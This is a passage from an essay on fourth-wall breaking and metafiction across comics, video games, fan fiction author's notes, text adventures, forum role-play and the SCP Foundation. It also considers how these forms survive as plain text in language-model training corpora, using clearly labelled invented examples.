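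Diep argues that the comic's case for animal rights rests on these scenes, which put Buddy in the position of an animal at the mercy of a human. Buddy and Crafty both beg a creator to stop the cruelty, both creators at first refuse, and similar red ink blots appear as each character leaves his world. The parallel is well supported, and Morrison brings up their own vegetarianism in the final conversation. Diep also claims that a cartoon coyote would inevitably have alienated readers, so a human hero had to take over the role. This is harder to believe, since the coyote's issue was nominated for an Eisner Award, a leading prize in American comics.

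The TV Tropes editors note that the comic makes clear that the Morrison whom Buddy meets, an author figure called the Writer, is as fictional as Buddy. Popverse's *Grant Morrison didn't mind that another writer killed off their comic book* reports that in 1991 the creators of the comic *Suicide Squad* added the Writer to the comic's team and killed the character off with a case of writer's block. That other creators could use and kill the Writer like any other character illustrates Lavocat's argument that such crossings reach only a reality inside the fiction.

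### She-Hulk and Deadpool

John Byrne started *The Sensational She-Hulk* at Marvel in 1989. Its heroine is the lawyer Jennifer Walters, who is large, green and very strong. On the first cover, she threatens to destroy readers' *X-Men* comics if they don't try hers, according to Marvel's list of its characters who break the fourth wall. Inside, she argues with the people who make the comic. The TV Tropes page on the series also describes her erasing herself from panels and grabbing narration boxes.

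Most of this is comedy, but Byrne gives one character a serious motive. Popverse's *The Sensational She-Hulk* describes issue 4, in which an older woman called Weezie tells Jennifer she will stay thirty-one "as long as you're in the comics". Weezie was once a comic-book heroine herself. When superheroes came back into fashion she retired, began to age and lost her husband to old age, so she schemed to become a supporting character in Jennifer's comic and live longer. Her situation resembles Buddy Baker's, but Byrne keeps the tone light. In issue 50 an editor announces that Byrne has died after he "tripped over a dangling sub-plot". He turns out to be alive and planning a cute children's version of the series, and She-Hulk throws him out of Marvel's offices, many floors up.

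When She-Hulk addresses the reader, the other heroes think she is talking to nobody, according to CBR, a comics news site that went through her appearances to see how they react. CBR also points out that Stan Lee and Jack Kirby established in an early issue of *Fantastic Four* that comics about superheroes exist inside Marvel's world, where the heroes are real. She-Hulk can therefore mention a comic book about herself without breaking the fourth wall, as a film star might mention her biography. Sancho Panza does the same when he corrects the printed history of his adventures. To count as a break, her remark has to show she knows that she exists only in the comic or that somebody outside it is looking at her.

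Deadpool, a scarred mercenary who can heal from almost anything, first appeared in 1990 as a villain and began talking to his readers some years later. Comics writers disagree about when:

| Source | First break | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Critical Hit's *You Don't Know Merc* | No. 0, a promotional issue | He addresses the audience, in a story outside the main continuity |
| ComicsAlliance | Cover of no. 11, "arguably" | He tells the audience that he is in a comic |
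| CBR | No. 28 | He talks to an old enemy, Bullseye |

Marvel counts the last of these because Deadpool remembers the specific issue in which he and Bullseye last met. A Critical Hit also has a second candidate, no. 27, in which he first addresses readers in the main series, though he is hallucinating. Some of these writers look for speech to the reader and others for a character's knowledge of being in a comic, and they disagree about whether covers and giveaways count. A program trained to recognise fourth-wall breaks from critics' writing would inherit these disagreements.

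In no. 37 the god Loki tells Deadpool that they are characters in a comic book and that the architect of their world is "a man with a typewriter". Deadpool is unmoved, unlike Buddy Baker, who is devastated by similar news. In a later story Deadpool has many people to kill and few pages left, so he proposes a montage and tells the reader which song to play or, if they don't own it, to "play whatever crap you like." PopOptiq reads many of his asides as signs that he has lost touch with his own reality, which would explain why the story around him continues as normal when he makes them.

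### Games that look things up

A printed character who says "I know you are reading this" is always right, because anyone who encounters the sentence is reading it. But the character can safely say only what is true of every reader. A video game runs on a machine that can look something up before a character speaks, so the character can say things that are true of only some players.

*Metal Gear Solid* (1998), a spy game for the PlayStation console, has an opponent called Psycho Mantis who claims to read minds. Before the fight, the program searches the player's memory card, which stores saved games, for files from other games by the same publisher. If it finds one from the vampire game *Castlevania*, Mantis says, "You like Castlevania, don't you?" He also calls the player careful or reckless depending on how often they have saved. He then tells the player to put the controller on the floor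 and promises to move it by willpower, and the program turns on the controller's vibration motors. During the fight he dodges nearly everything until the player plugs the controller into the console's second socket, which Mantis supposedly can't read.

This is a conjuring trick, and no character in the story is troubled by it. Mantis speaks to Snake, the soldier whom the player controls, but Snake has no memory card, so the remarks make sense only to the player. Snake's commanding officer, who suggests the second socket over the radio, also tells him which buttons to press. Characters in many games do this to teach the controls, so talk of buttons and saving is common in the text of games whose characters don't know they are in a game.

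In *The Stanley Parable* (2013), an office worker named Stanley finds that his colleagues have disappeared, and a narrator tells his story in the past tense slightly before it happens. When Stanley reaches two open doors, the narrator says that "he entered the door on his left", but the player can take him through the other one. The program tracks Stanley's position and plays the matching recording, so the narrator then supposes that Stanley wanted to see the staff lounge first. The narrator gets more irritable with each act of disobedience. Stanley can actually disobey his narrator, unlike Fowles's hero, whose narrator only claimed that he had. But he can do so only where the designers foresaw it and recorded a reply.

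In one ending of *The Stanley Parable*, the player unplugs a telephone instead of answering it, and the narrator realises that he has been dealing with a real person. The player then looks down from above at Stanley, who stands motionless and silent while the narrator pleads with him to do something. The narrator's crisis is rather moving for a comedy.

In *Undertale* (2015), the player controls a child in an underground country of monsters and can kill or befriend them. An early opponent, Toriel, is a motherly monster who wants to keep the child safe. A player who regrets killing her can reload an earlier save and spare her, but the program keeps a separate record of her death that reloading doesn't erase. A talking flower called Flowey then says, "You murdered her," and adds that the player went back out of regret.

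In Undertale, Flowey describes saving as a power to reshape the world, and other characters talk about timelines. Sans, a skeleton who jokes constantly, has lost interest in making plans because he knows that one day "it's all going to be reset". He despairs over this, though he never says that he is in a game. A search for phrases like "fictional character" would miss both him and Flowey. If a player kills everyone, the game also keeps a record that survives an ordinary restart and spoils the happy ending of later playthroughs.

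*Doki Doki Literature Club* (2017) starts as a romance about a boy who joins a school poetry club. After one of the girls, Sayori, kills herself, the game restarts without her, and its text and images begin to glitch. Monika, the club's president, has realized she is in a game and has been tampering with the other girls to get the player for herself. Eventually the rest of the game world is gone, and she sits across a table from the player and talks to the person at the computer, not the boy in the story. The program may look up the name on the computer's user account so she can use it. To continue, the player has to leave the game window, find a folder of files named after the characters, and delete Monika's. She cries out in pain when the program detects that the file is missing.

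Deadpool enjoys knowing that he is a fictional character, while Monika can't bear knowing that she is one and harms others because of it. Deleting Monika's file really removes it from the player's disk, but the file is Monika only within the fiction. Her lines are stored elsewhere, and she goes on speaking after the file is gone. In all four games, the program can give a character a true remark about the player, but the character who seems to know it is as fictional as Hobday. People wrote all these lines in advance, unlike those of the *Skyrim* characters that run on a language model, and the program only controls when they appear.

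### What is left when the pictures are gone

A predictor trained only on text learns about Daffy's eraser and the buzzing controller from what people have written down about them, which they do for different purposes. A game-text dump, in the last row below, is a file of text extracted from a game's data.

| Form | What it usually keeps | What it usually loses |
|---|---|---|
| Script | Dialogue and planned action | Changes made during production |
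| Subtitles | Dialogue, in order | Action, and often who is speaking |
| Fan transcript | Dialogue, speakers, some action | Whatever the transcriber skipped |
| Plot summary | Events, in order | The characters' own words |
| Review | A judgement and some examples | Most of the story |
| Trope-wiki entry | A label, a short account, sometimes a quoted line | The rest of the scene |
| Game-text dump | Lines from every path through the game | Often their order, and what triggers them |

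Subtitles for *Duck Amuck* would contain Daffy Duck's complaints about the scenery without showing that it had changed, while a plot summary would explain the changes but leave out most of the complaints.

Suppose that Hobday, who lost his cat and found his back door open, had a comic of his own. Part of the script, invented like everything else about him, might read:

> Panel 4. The kitchen. The back door stands open. Hobday looks straight out of the panel. HOBDAY: I shut that. I know you are reading this, so you saw me do it.

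And a fan might write on a wiki:

> Hobday breaks the fourth wall in the first issue, when he complains to the reader about the door.

The script contains a performed break, in which Hobday speaks to the reader. The wiki entry contains a described break, which is a true statement by a real person about a story. The two share almost no wording. The description names the device and uses the third person, and the performance does neither. A program trained only on descriptions could learn that Hobday speaks to the reader without seeing an example of how he sounds.

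Text corpora probably contain many labelled descriptions of fourth-wall breaks in comics and far fewer of the breaks themselves, though nobody appears to have counted. The words in a comic are part of the drawing, so they reach a text corpus only if somebody types them out or a program reads them off the image. In a column on She-Hulk, for example, CBR's columnist writes that people think She-Hulk is talking to herself, "as seen in #39", and then prints the panel. A plain-text copy would keep the claim but lose the panel that supports it. Each famous scene also attracts many descriptions, and Marvel, CBR and Popverse have all described She-Hulk's.

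Trope wikis add a great deal more. *Analyzing Gender Bias within Narrative Tropes* (2020) used a copy of TV Tropes with 30,000 tropes and 1.9 million examples of them from film, television and literature. The examples average 63 tokens (words or parts of words) each, or about 120 million in total. Only a small part of that text can concern the fourth wall, but the study also left out web comics and video games, where such examples are plentiful. García-Ortega (2020), in *Tropes in films*, found that the numbers of tropes and films on the wiki had doubled between 2016 and 2020, while the links between them had quadrupled. The wiki covers popular films more than independent ones, according to *Overview of PicTropes, a film trope dataset* (2018), so characters like Deadpool probably attract many of the descriptions.

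Some TV Tropes entries also quote the works they describe. *Fourth-Wall Observer*, a page about characters who are the only ones to notice the fourth wall, has twelve entries for live-action films, and four of them quote a line from the film. One entry reports that Ferris Bueller talks to the audience throughout *Ferris Bueller's Day Off*, then gives his words after the credits: "You're still here? It's over! Go home! Go." The label, the description and the character's own words appear together, which should help a language model connect them. Twelve entries are too few to estimate how often the wiki as a whole includes such quotations.

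Editors sometimes use the device in their own entries. The medium-awareness page has an entry on Pinkie Pie, a cartoon pony whom fan writers like to portray as aware of her own story. The entry lists her habits in an ordinary tone until she interrupts halfway through the word "while" with "HEY EVERYPONY!" and starts comparing the wiki with a stricter one she has visited. The description resumes after an "*ahem*".

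Researchers have built datasets that pair labels with performances, such as film quotes, as well as with descriptions, such as synopses. *A Survey of Personality, Persona, and Profile in Conversational Agents and Chatbots* (2024) lists one that links 15,608 film quotes to character types such as the Lovable Rogue. *Situation and Behavior Understanding by Trope Detection on Films* (2021) labels 5,623 film synopses with 95 tropes. Neither dataset is about fourth-wall breaks.

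Scripts and subtitles are a more serious problem for the inference because they are long. A film script of, say, 20,000 words is as long as several hundred wiki examples. If its hero talks to the camera throughout, the script may contain more words of performed fourth-wall breaking than all the wiki entries about him combined. There could still be more separate passages that describe the breaks than perform them. In subtitles, though, many of the performances would be hard to recognise. The politicians in both versions of *House of Cards* explain their schemes to the camera, and without the picture these speeches can look like remarks to a colleague. The heroine of *Fleabag* often just glances at the camera, which leaves no dialogue.

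For games with a lot of dialogue, the inference may well be wrong. A complete dump of *The Stanley Parable* would consist largely of the narrator's replies to players who disobey him, and would include more of them than any single playthrough. Games played entirely in text are made of words to begin with. But a bare list of Mantis's lines would include some that call the player careful and others that call the player reckless, without the memory card data that determines which apply. A language model could learn from that list how a character sounds when he claims to know the player's habits, but not that the game checks those habits first.

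## Fan fiction and its author's notes

Fan fiction is fiction, usually written without pay, about characters and worlds that somebody else invented. Both the writer and the readers of a story about Wolverine, a hero of Marvel's *X-Men* comics, know that he comes from a comic, so the writer can easily make a joke of him finding out.

Fan fiction first circulated in zines, magazines that fans printed themselves, and some of it was already about fan fiction. *Self-Insert Fanfiction as Digital Technology of the Self* (Sapuridis and Alberto, 2022) retells a ten-paragraph parody by the *Star Trek* fan Paula Smith. Her Lieutenant Mary Sue wins the admiration of every male officer on the *Enterprise*, saves a mission and dies, mourned by everyone. Fans still use "Mary Sue" for a heroine so perfect that readers suspect she stands for the writer.

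In the 1990s much fan fiction moved to mailing lists, newsgroups (public message boards that predate the web) and small websites. One site linked to about 700 archives of comics stories alone at its height, according to *Comic Fan-Fiction Authors' Network*, an entry in Fanlore, a wiki where fans record their own history. Large general archives later took over. *Reviews Matter* (Frens, Davis and colleagues, 2018) reports that a copy of FanFiction.Net made in January and February 2017 contained 6.8 million stories in 28.5 million chapters, about 61.5 billion words.

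Archive of Our Own, usually called AO3, is a non-profit archive that fans built and run. It opened in 2009 and held almost seven million works in 2020, according to Boyd (2020), in *The Archive of Our Own and the Stakes of Publishing Fanfiction*. AO3's front page listed 16.55 million works in late December 2025, and about six months later the archive had 17.88 million. These totals include art, videos and recordings, so they can't be compared directly with a count of stories.

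### Characters who know

Fans call stories like the Wolverine joke metafic. Fanlore's *Metafic* uses the term for fan fiction whose characters interact with their author or otherwise know that they are fictional. The term is narrower than metafiction because it excludes stories in which a narrator merely talks to the reader.

One of the best-documented examples began on 5 December 1996, when a comics fan who wrote as Kielle posted "Subreality Hopscotch" to a newsgroup. In an interview quoted in Fanlore's *Subreality Cafe*, she said she had been indexing other people's stories by character, had just finished Wolverine, and wondered what he would think if he remembered being in all of them. In her story he remembers, and dislikes it. Another writer, Bones, posted a sequel a month later. These stories gave rise to the Subreality Café, a bar on the border between the real world and the imagined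 one, where characters drink when nobody is writing about them. Other fans started setting stories there, and the café got its own subject label, mailing list and archive. The archive eventually held work by 198 authors.

Fanlore's *Subreality Cafe/Locations* records an early rule that let writers into the café only on "Writer's Nights", and much of the fun lay in explaining how a writer had got around it. A second café catered to writers, and Pinocchio guarded its door against characters who wanted to hassle them. The regulars wrote themselves into the stories under fixed identities, such as Kielle's, the Scribe. Fans call a story in which the author meets the characters "authorfic".

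The set-up resembles the Red Swan Hotel in *At Swim-Two-Birds*, where Dermot Trellis lodges his characters, except that the café's customers come and go as they please. They already know they are fictional, so a search for the disbelief found in *Mist* and Pirandello's play would find little here, and most of the talk can be ordinary grumbling. Robert Louis Stevenson did something similar in a dialogue published in 1896, in which characters from *Treasure Island* discuss which of them their author loves most.

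Film and television gave fans another way to let characters learn that they are fictional, because a character can meet the actor who plays him. In "Swap Meet", a pair of linked stories from 1998, Lois Lane and Clark Kent land in a universe where Teri Hatcher and Dean Cain play them on television, while the two actors land in Metropolis. In "And Be One Traveler" (2006), an actor from the science-fiction series *Stargate Atlantis* is stranded in a real Atlantis and has to tell its residents that their lives are a television programme in his world. Fans had been writing such stories for years by 2011, when the series *Supernatural* sent its own heroes to a world where everyone took them for actors.

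The residents of Atlantis get milder news than Augusto got from Unamuno, because they are fictional only in the actor's universe. They are real in their own, so they can be appalled without doubting that they are alive. The alternate universe lets the writer use the comedy of the discovery without raising doubts about whether the characters exist.

Characters can also read about themselves. Fans of Harry Potter wrote many stories in which the characters read the Harry Potter books, and fans of other novels took up the idea. If Hobday had a fandom, one of its members might write:

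> "'Hobday put the kettle on and went to look for the cat,'" Hobday read aloud. He turned back a page. "I did not. It was on already."

This is Sancho Panza's complaint about the history of his master, except that the fan can quote the original line and let Hobday answer it. In *Through the 4th Wall, Darkly* (Gairid, 2011), the vampires of Anne Rice's novels treat some of the books about them as untrue, much as Don Quixote treats Avellaneda's sequel. When the characters read fan fiction instead, the writer is usually criticizing the habits of other fans. A Superman story from 2012 is about what would happen if the computers at Clark Kent's newspaper connected to a real archive of stories about him.

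Sapuridis and Alberto searched four sites for Harry Potter stories labelled "self-insert", in which the writer puts herself into the story. They found that several of the most popular ones on AO3 have a present-day heroine who wakes up as a new character in Harry's world and remembers the books, so she knows that everyone around her comes from a novel. In "Rose Petal Red", which runs to almost 648,000 words, the heroine dies in a car crash and becomes the twin of Harry's friend Ginny Weasley. Some of these writers are open about basing the heroine on themselves. The writer of another such story calls it "grossly self-indulgent" and mentions changing a few details of her own life for privacy.

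### Stories about "you"

Reader-insert stories put the reader, instead of the writer, among the characters. The protagonist is "you", who usually falls in love with a character from the original work. Fans label these stories "xReader", where the x marks the romance. Fanlore's *Reader-Insert* dates the earliest surviving examples to 1999. FanFiction.Net banned "you-based" stories in 2005, but Sapuridis and Alberto still found many there.

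The writer doesn't know who will read the story, so she leaves gaps for the reader's details. "Y/N" stands for "your name", "(h/c)" for hair colour and "(e/c)" for eye colour. If Effie is reading, "Y/N waits outside" becomes "Effie waits outside". The gaps are like the blank page Sterne left for his readers, but much smaller, and a story can have dozens of them. A browser add-on can fill them in. Without it, the placeholders stay in the text, even in dialogue. Fanlore's *Y/N* quotes a story in which a boyfriend reassures the heroine by saying "It's cute (YN)!" and neither character notices anything odd.

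Reader-insert stories all count as ontological metalepsis because the "you" acts inside the scene, but they do so without any mention that a reader has entered the story. Calvino's "you" is reading a novel by Calvino, whereas the "you" of a typical Harry Potter reader-insert is a pupil at Hogwarts, perhaps with a house and a family tree, and has no reason to suspect that Hogwarts is made up. The second person here is a way of telling a love story. Counting these stories as metafiction would give a much larger total, consisting mostly of stories whose characters believe they are real.

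Reader-inserts can be very popular. Wattpad, a site with many teenage writers, showed 23.5 million reads for one Harry Potter reader-insert of 157 chapters. Not all of these stories address the reader as "you". Sapuridis and Alberto found that most "Y/N" stories on Tumblr, a blogging site, were in the third person and used "Y/N" like any other name, while several on Wattpad used "I". One writer on AO3, listing what Fred Weasley would do with "you", switched to "my" in the middle of an item, which suggests she had been picturing herself.

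### The writer's own voice

Fan writers also speak to their readers as themselves, in author's notes. Here is a whole chapter, invented and shorter than most:

> A/N: Sorry this took a month, exams. Thank you to everyone who reviewed! To whoever asked about the cat: wait and see.
>
> Disclaimer: I don't own Hobday. If I did, he would have a first name.
>
> On with the chapter!
>
> Hobday pushed the table against the back door and sat on it. "Nobody is coming in tonight," he said. (A/N: yes, the table was in the garden last time. He carried it in.) Behind him somebody knocked.
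>
> A/N: Cliffhanger, sorry! Reviews make me write faster.

The opening note contains an apology, an excuse, thanks and a reply to one reader. All of these are normal. Szczepaniak (2024), in *The differences between author's notes on FanFiction.net and AO3*, went through the Polish Harry Potter stories on the two archives from 2011 to 2021, 2,906 on FanFiction.Net and 1,799 on AO3. She found at least one note in 63% and 68% of them respectively. Among the works with notes, these were some of the things writers put in them:

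| Content of the notes | FanFiction.Net | AO3 |
|---|---|---|
| A request, most often for comments | 42% | 24% |
| Good wishes to readers | 28% | 16% |
| Thanks to readers | 26% | 11% |
| Personal news offered as an excuse | 15% | 5% |
| The writer's present mood | 9% | 3% |

Szczepaniak attributes most of the gap to how the sites work. Writers on AO3 can reply directly under a comment, but on FanFiction.Net they can reply publicly only through a note in the next chapter, so the chapters fill up with answers to questions stored elsewhere. For example, the reader who asked about Hobday's cat appears in the text only as "whoever asked".

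The disclaimer began as protection against legal complaints, but Herzog (2012), in *But this is my story*, observes that many writers now treat it as a joke. One fan of *Supernatural*, whose heroes are the Winchester brothers, conceded that she didn't own the series and added, "I am working on kidnapping myself a pair of Winchesters". The joke depends on treating the brothers as both property and living people in the same sentence, since only a living person can be kidnapped. In Semeijn's terms, "I don't own Hobday" is a real assertion about an invented character, because nobody can hold the copyright in a real man. When the story starts after the disclaimer, its narrator describes Hobday as if he were real.

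The note in the middle of the scene is meant only for the reader, like Trollope's promise about Eleanor. But Trollope's interruption was part of a finished novel, while the fan is correcting a mistake after publication, as Cervantes did when he used a new chapter to fix the mistake about Sancho's donkey. She makes her correction in a bracket, and only that bracket and the letters "A/N" separate her voice from Hobday's.

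Herzog calls such mid-story notes very rare, though she gives no count, and some readers dislike them enough to have started a forum thread called "Annoying Author's Notes". She mainly argues that fans use notes to claim authority over both the makers of the original and their own readers. "If you don't agree with this story, then fine. Don't review," one fan wrote. Her examples are convincing evidence that some writers do this, but they don't show what notes are usually like, because she started with about 2,000 stories and picked 250 writers whose notes made strong claims of this kind. Szczepaniak's figures, which come from an unselected collection, suggest that a typical note is friendlier and aimed more at getting comments.

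### When the page layout disappears

On FanFiction.Net, writers upload their notes as part of the chapter, so they have to show where the notes stop. Szczepaniak found that they often open a note by greeting readers and close it by wishing them fun or inviting them to read. "On with the chapter!" is one such invitation. AO3 provides separate boxes for notes before and after the text, and writers there use such phrases less because the page already shows the boundary.

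Now suppose that a program saves the AO3 version of Hobday's chapter as plain text and discards the boxes, their labels and the paragraph breaks:

> Sorry this took a month, exams. Thank you to everyone who commented! I don't own Hobday. Hobday pushed the table against the back door and sat on it. "Nobody is coming in tonight," he said. Behind him somebody knocked. Cliffhanger, sorry!

Without a label, a person can still tell who is speaking, but a text predictor has to work it out from the wording, since nothing marks the third sentence as a statement about the story and the fourth as part of it. The predictor could learn that talk of exams and comments tends to come before a shift to the third person, and that an apology may follow a knock at the door. The label "A/N" makes this much easier because it is a strong cue that the next words will be the writer's, just as "OOC" shows that a role-player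 is speaking as themselves.

AO3 puts author's notes in separate boxes, so a program can remove them automatically if the copy keeps the page's underlying code. On FanFiction.Net, a program would have to recognise each note by its label or style, and would miss some. Whether a model's training text includes the notes therefore depends on the archive and on how somebody prepared the copy. This question became pressing when a large scrape of AO3 appeared in 2025.

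The 61.5 billion words from FanFiction.Net must therefore also include many words of notes. If half of the 28.5 million chapters had 40 words of notes each (the half and the 40 are invented), the notes would come to 570 million words, a little under 1% of the total. Some chapters consist entirely of notes, although the site forbids this. Frens and colleagues found a final chapter that reads "I LOVE YOU GUYS! HAVE ALL THE COOKIES!" and continues with dozens of lines of cookies made from punctuation marks. They excluded it from their vocabulary analysis, along with other extremely repetitive or varied chapters and those shorter than 100 words. Filters like these remove chapters like that one, but they don't remove an apology at the top of a normal chapter.

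### What tags can't count

AO3's tags could help show how common these devices are, because writers label their works with them and the site shows how many works carry each one. There are tags for metafiction, fourth-wall breaking, reader-insert and characters reading fan fiction, among many others, but the totals change constantly and nobody seems to have published dated counts for these four. The closest finding, which Fanlore attributes to a fan statistician, is that "Reader" was among the character tags that gained the most works in 2021. Someone could produce the missing counts from trentmkelly's *Archive of Our Own (AO3) Fanfiction Metadata Archive Dataset*, which lists the tags of about 13 million works.

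Selecting works by tag would include some that don't belong. The tags "Reader" and "You" also cover characters who really have those names. Among fans, "breaking the fourth wall" can also refer to the barrier between fans and the people who make a series, as Fanlore's *Breaking the Fourth Wall* explains, so a story with that tag may have no character who knows he is fictional. One of the most popular Harry Potter works under "Reader-Insert", 210,000 words long, has an invented heroine and none of the usual gaps for the reader, and Sapuridis and Alberto could find no explanation for the tag. Part of the reason may be that writers use tags to signal which community they belong to as well as to describe their work, as Yang (2026) concluded in *A Computational Analysis of the Style and Semiotics of AO3 Communities* after studying about 18,000 works.

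The count would also miss works, since writers don't have to tag a fourth-wall break and may prefer not to spoil the surprise. Those who do tag it can use any wording, and readers can't filter by that wording until volunteers link it to a standard tag. Archive of Our Own was still announcing new standard tags in late 2025, so a total can jump even when no new stories have been written. Metafiction can't be counted by genre on FanFiction.Net, where writers choose one or two genres from a fixed list that doesn't include it.

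Even perfect tagging would not show what proportion of passages break the fourth wall, which is the figure that matters for predicting text, because a tag applies to a whole work. "Rose Petal Red" counts as one work, and so does a hundred-word joke or a long romance that acknowledges the reader only once. To estimate the proportion, someone would have to draw works at random, tagged or not, and mark the passages by hand, as Claridge did with the word "reader". The sample would have to include the author's notes, because story tags don't cover disclaimers such as "I don't own Hobday".

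## Text adventures, forum role-play and the SCP Foundation

A text adventure is a computer game played entirely in text. The program prints a description of a place, the player types a command such as "open door", and the program prints the result. Will Crowther wrote the first famous one, *Adventure*, in the mid-1970s, and Don Woods enlarged it in 1977. Its narrator tells the player at the start, "I will be your eyes and hands." The story therefore has an "I", who does the looking and carrying, and a "you", who stands at the end of a road near a forest. If "you" die, the "I" admits, "I've never really done this before," and offers to attempt a reincarnation.

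In a text adventure, a real person types the reader's part, whereas Sterne had to invent the lines of the "Madam" who argues with Tristram Shandy. The game's author has to prepare replies in advance for whatever the player might try.

Infocom, the company that published *Zork*, sold many text adventures in the 1980s, and amateurs later made their own with free tools such as Inform. Nelson (1994) dedicated the Inform manual to Crowther, Woods and Infocom's authors. In these games, the player plays a character in a story, as *What Happens in a Game* in the Inform 7 Handbook explains. Inform's *The world model described* sets out the rules that support "the illusion of describing a physically real environment", such as what can contain what and how time passes.

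Here is part of an invented game about Hobday, with the levels marked. Lines that begin with ">" are the player's.

| On the screen | Level |
|---|---|
| HOBDAY'S KITCHEN. An interactive mystery. Release 2. | Real world: the author labels the product |
| You are in your kitchen. The back door stands open. There is no cat. | Narration about the characters' world |
| > shut door | The player tells "you" what to do in that world |
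| You shut it. You are sure you did this earlier. | Narration about the characters' world |
| > reason with door | The player tries to act in that world |
| I don't know how to "reason". | Unclear: the narrator or the program, to the player |
| > save | Real world: the player operates the program |
| Saved. | Real world: the program confirms |
| > wait | The player tells "you" what to do in that world |
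| Time passes. Behind you, the door opens. | Narration about the characters' world |

The "you" refers to both Hobday in his kitchen and the person at the keyboard. This rarely confuses anybody, because the command usually makes it clear who should act. For example, Hobday can shut a door but can't save a game.

Inform 7's *Out of world actions* puts commands like "save" and "quit" in a separate category. These commands control the program that simulates the world, not anything inside it, so the game's clock doesn't advance. The door behind Hobday won't open until the player types a command that takes up a turn, however long she spends saving. *Actions*, an index for one Inform game, lists fifteen standard commands of this kind. One of them starts a transcript, a text file that records the session, and this command is often why the story survives as plain text.

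Authors can break the separation on purpose. Inform's *Library actions* mentions a room in Infocom's *Spellbreaker* where the player can't save, so she can't make a risky guess and then go back to an earlier save. The characters in *Spellbreaker* still don't know that saving exists, whereas Flowey in *Undertale* talks about it.

The speaker of the reply "I don't know how to 'reason'" is harder to identify. The reply would fit the helpful "I" who carries things in *Adventure*, but in most later games it is a stock message about the program's limits. According to the glossary of the *Inform Beginner's Guide*, Inform comes with a library that includes default answers and the parser, the part of the program that interprets commands. Many game authors leave some of these answers unchanged, so the same sentences recur in unrelated games. A text predictor trained on many transcripts could learn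 them word for word, and could also learn that the story then resumes as if nobody had spoken.

### When the narrator has a personality

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* (1984), which Douglas Adams and Steve Meretzky wrote for Infocom, has a narrator who lies. He tries to talk the player out of entering one part of a spaceship and gives in only if she keeps insisting. The game also quotes back something the player typed earlier. The narrator reports that when she said it, a hole opened in space and time and carried her words to a distant galaxy, where they started a war.

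A typed command normally exists in the story only as whatever "you" then do. Here the wording itself becomes an event in the characters' world. This is a kind of ontological crossing, and a better one than a novelist could manage, because the words really did come from a person outside the story.

Jeremy Freese's *Violet* (2008) instead explains who is narrating. The player is a graduate student who must write a thousand words of his dissertation in one day, or his girlfriend, Violet, will leave him. Violet isn't in the room, and the narration is what he imagines her saying, so descriptions include pet names and the usual refusals of commands become teasing. She never mentions that she is narrating a game, so *Violet* is barely metafiction, even though it makes the narrator a character, which text adventures normally don't do. AI Dungeon, a later game, used a language model to write all of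 its narration.

### Role-players and game masters

In forum and chat role-play, several people write a story together, each playing a character. A player posts what her character does and says, and the others reply, either in a fixed order or whenever they have time. Many groups have a game master, who describes the surroundings, plays the minor characters and decides whether risky actions succeed, often by rolling dice. The role comes from tabletop games such as *Dungeons & Dragons* (1974).

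Players also have to talk as themselves, to settle whose turn it is or to apologise for a late reply. They mark this out-of-character speech with "OOC", double brackets or slashes, and many put their characters' actions between asterisks. Groups differ in their conventions. An invented post by a game master might read:

> The latch lifts by itself. Outside, a voice you don't know is calling the cat by name. Hobday, roll to see whether you scream. ((Effie, you're up next. And nobody kills the cat without asking me first.))

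The latch and the voice are part of the scene in the kitchen, and the brackets enclose a message to a player called Effie. The order to roll has no brackets and uses the character's name, Hobday, but it is meant for the person who plays him, who has the dice. A predictor that relied on the brackets alone would therefore treat the order as part of the story.

Role-players call it "metagaming" when a character acts on something that only the player knows. If a player has read that the voice outside is a trap, her character still has to walk into it, and most groups treat anything else as cheating. Role-play threads therefore contain a lot of discussion of the story as fiction, on the same page as characters who must never benefit from it. Counting these out-of-character remarks as fourth-wall breaks would give a high total even for stories whose characters never suspect they are fictional.

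Real threads are messier. *The SCP Foundation (Special Containment Procedures!)* (sowut123, Nambaseking01 and EZ-Games, 2019) is a thread on the forum of Scratch, a programming site for children. In one line, written as an action between asterisks, someone drinks one numbered SCP object from another. Next to it are "It's time to discuss 500 my boys" and a puzzled "Uhh what do you mean?!" In a plain-text copy, the drinking appears under all three names, probably because people quoted one another's posts. A person guesses this at once, but a language model might equally learn that participants in such threads take turns performing the same action.

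### Quests and votes

A quest is a role-play with one hero and many players. The writer posts a chapter that stops at a decision, the readers vote, and the writer counts the votes and continues the story accordingly. A chapter about Hobday might end like this:

> Somebody knocks a second time. What does Hobday do?
>
> [ ] Open the door.
>
> [ ] Hide behind the table.
>
> [ ] Something else (write it in).

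Readers of a forum quest vote by copying the option they want and putting an X in its box, often adding a paragraph of argument. Between chapters, they may debate the character Hobday's chances for pages, though they know he is invented. In the next chapter, Hobday hides behind the table, as they voted, and believes it was his own idea. Henry James complained that Trollope had admitted his story could take any turn the reader liked, and a quest's story can do so if enough readers agree.

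Unlike an apology for a late reply, the vote helps predict what happens next. If forty people have voted for the table and three for the door, Hobday will almost certainly hide, so text from outside the story is the best available evidence of what will happen inside it. Removing the votes to get cleaner fiction would make chapter openings harder to predict.

Readers of Andrew Hussie's web comic *Homestuck* (2009–2016) at first suggested commands, as in a text adventure, and Hussie chose among them until there were too many to deal with. He then made the commands part of the plot. A wanderer in a desert finds a computer terminal and types orders, which the young hero hears in his head. A character now gives the kind of orders that readers were used to thinking of as coming from people like themselves.

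Some documents for players put rules and story in the same paragraph. In Sentry342's *One Helluva Broken Day*, the sun has become lethal and killed 6.8 billion people within a day, and the text uses "you" both to describe this and to explain rules and points. Its setting comes from the SCP Foundation, as did the objects in the Scratch thread.

### The SCP Foundation

The SCP Foundation is a shared writing project about an invented secret organisation of the same name, which captures impossible and dangerous things and hides them from the public. "SCP" stands for "Special Containment Procedures" and for the motto "Secure, Contain, Protect". *The Unsung Muse of Speculative Fiction Is a Wikipedia Community* (2020) dates the first file to 22 June 2007, when somebody posted it on the message board 4chan. That file describes SCP-173, a statue that attacks people when nobody is looking at it. Others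 wrote more files in the same form, and the collection moved to its present wiki in July 2008.

Each file has a number and an object class, which is "Safe", "Euclid" or "Keter", from easiest to hardest to contain. The containment procedures usually come before the description, so the reader may learn that nobody can enter a room alone before learning what is in it. Black bars hide names and dates, and "[DATA EXPUNGED]" replaces details the writer leaves to the imagination. *Title Redacted per Order of the O5 Council* (Nieminen, 2021), a master's thesis on horror in the wiki's files, examines how the report format, the lists and the gaps tell the story. The O5 Council is the committee that runs the Foundation.

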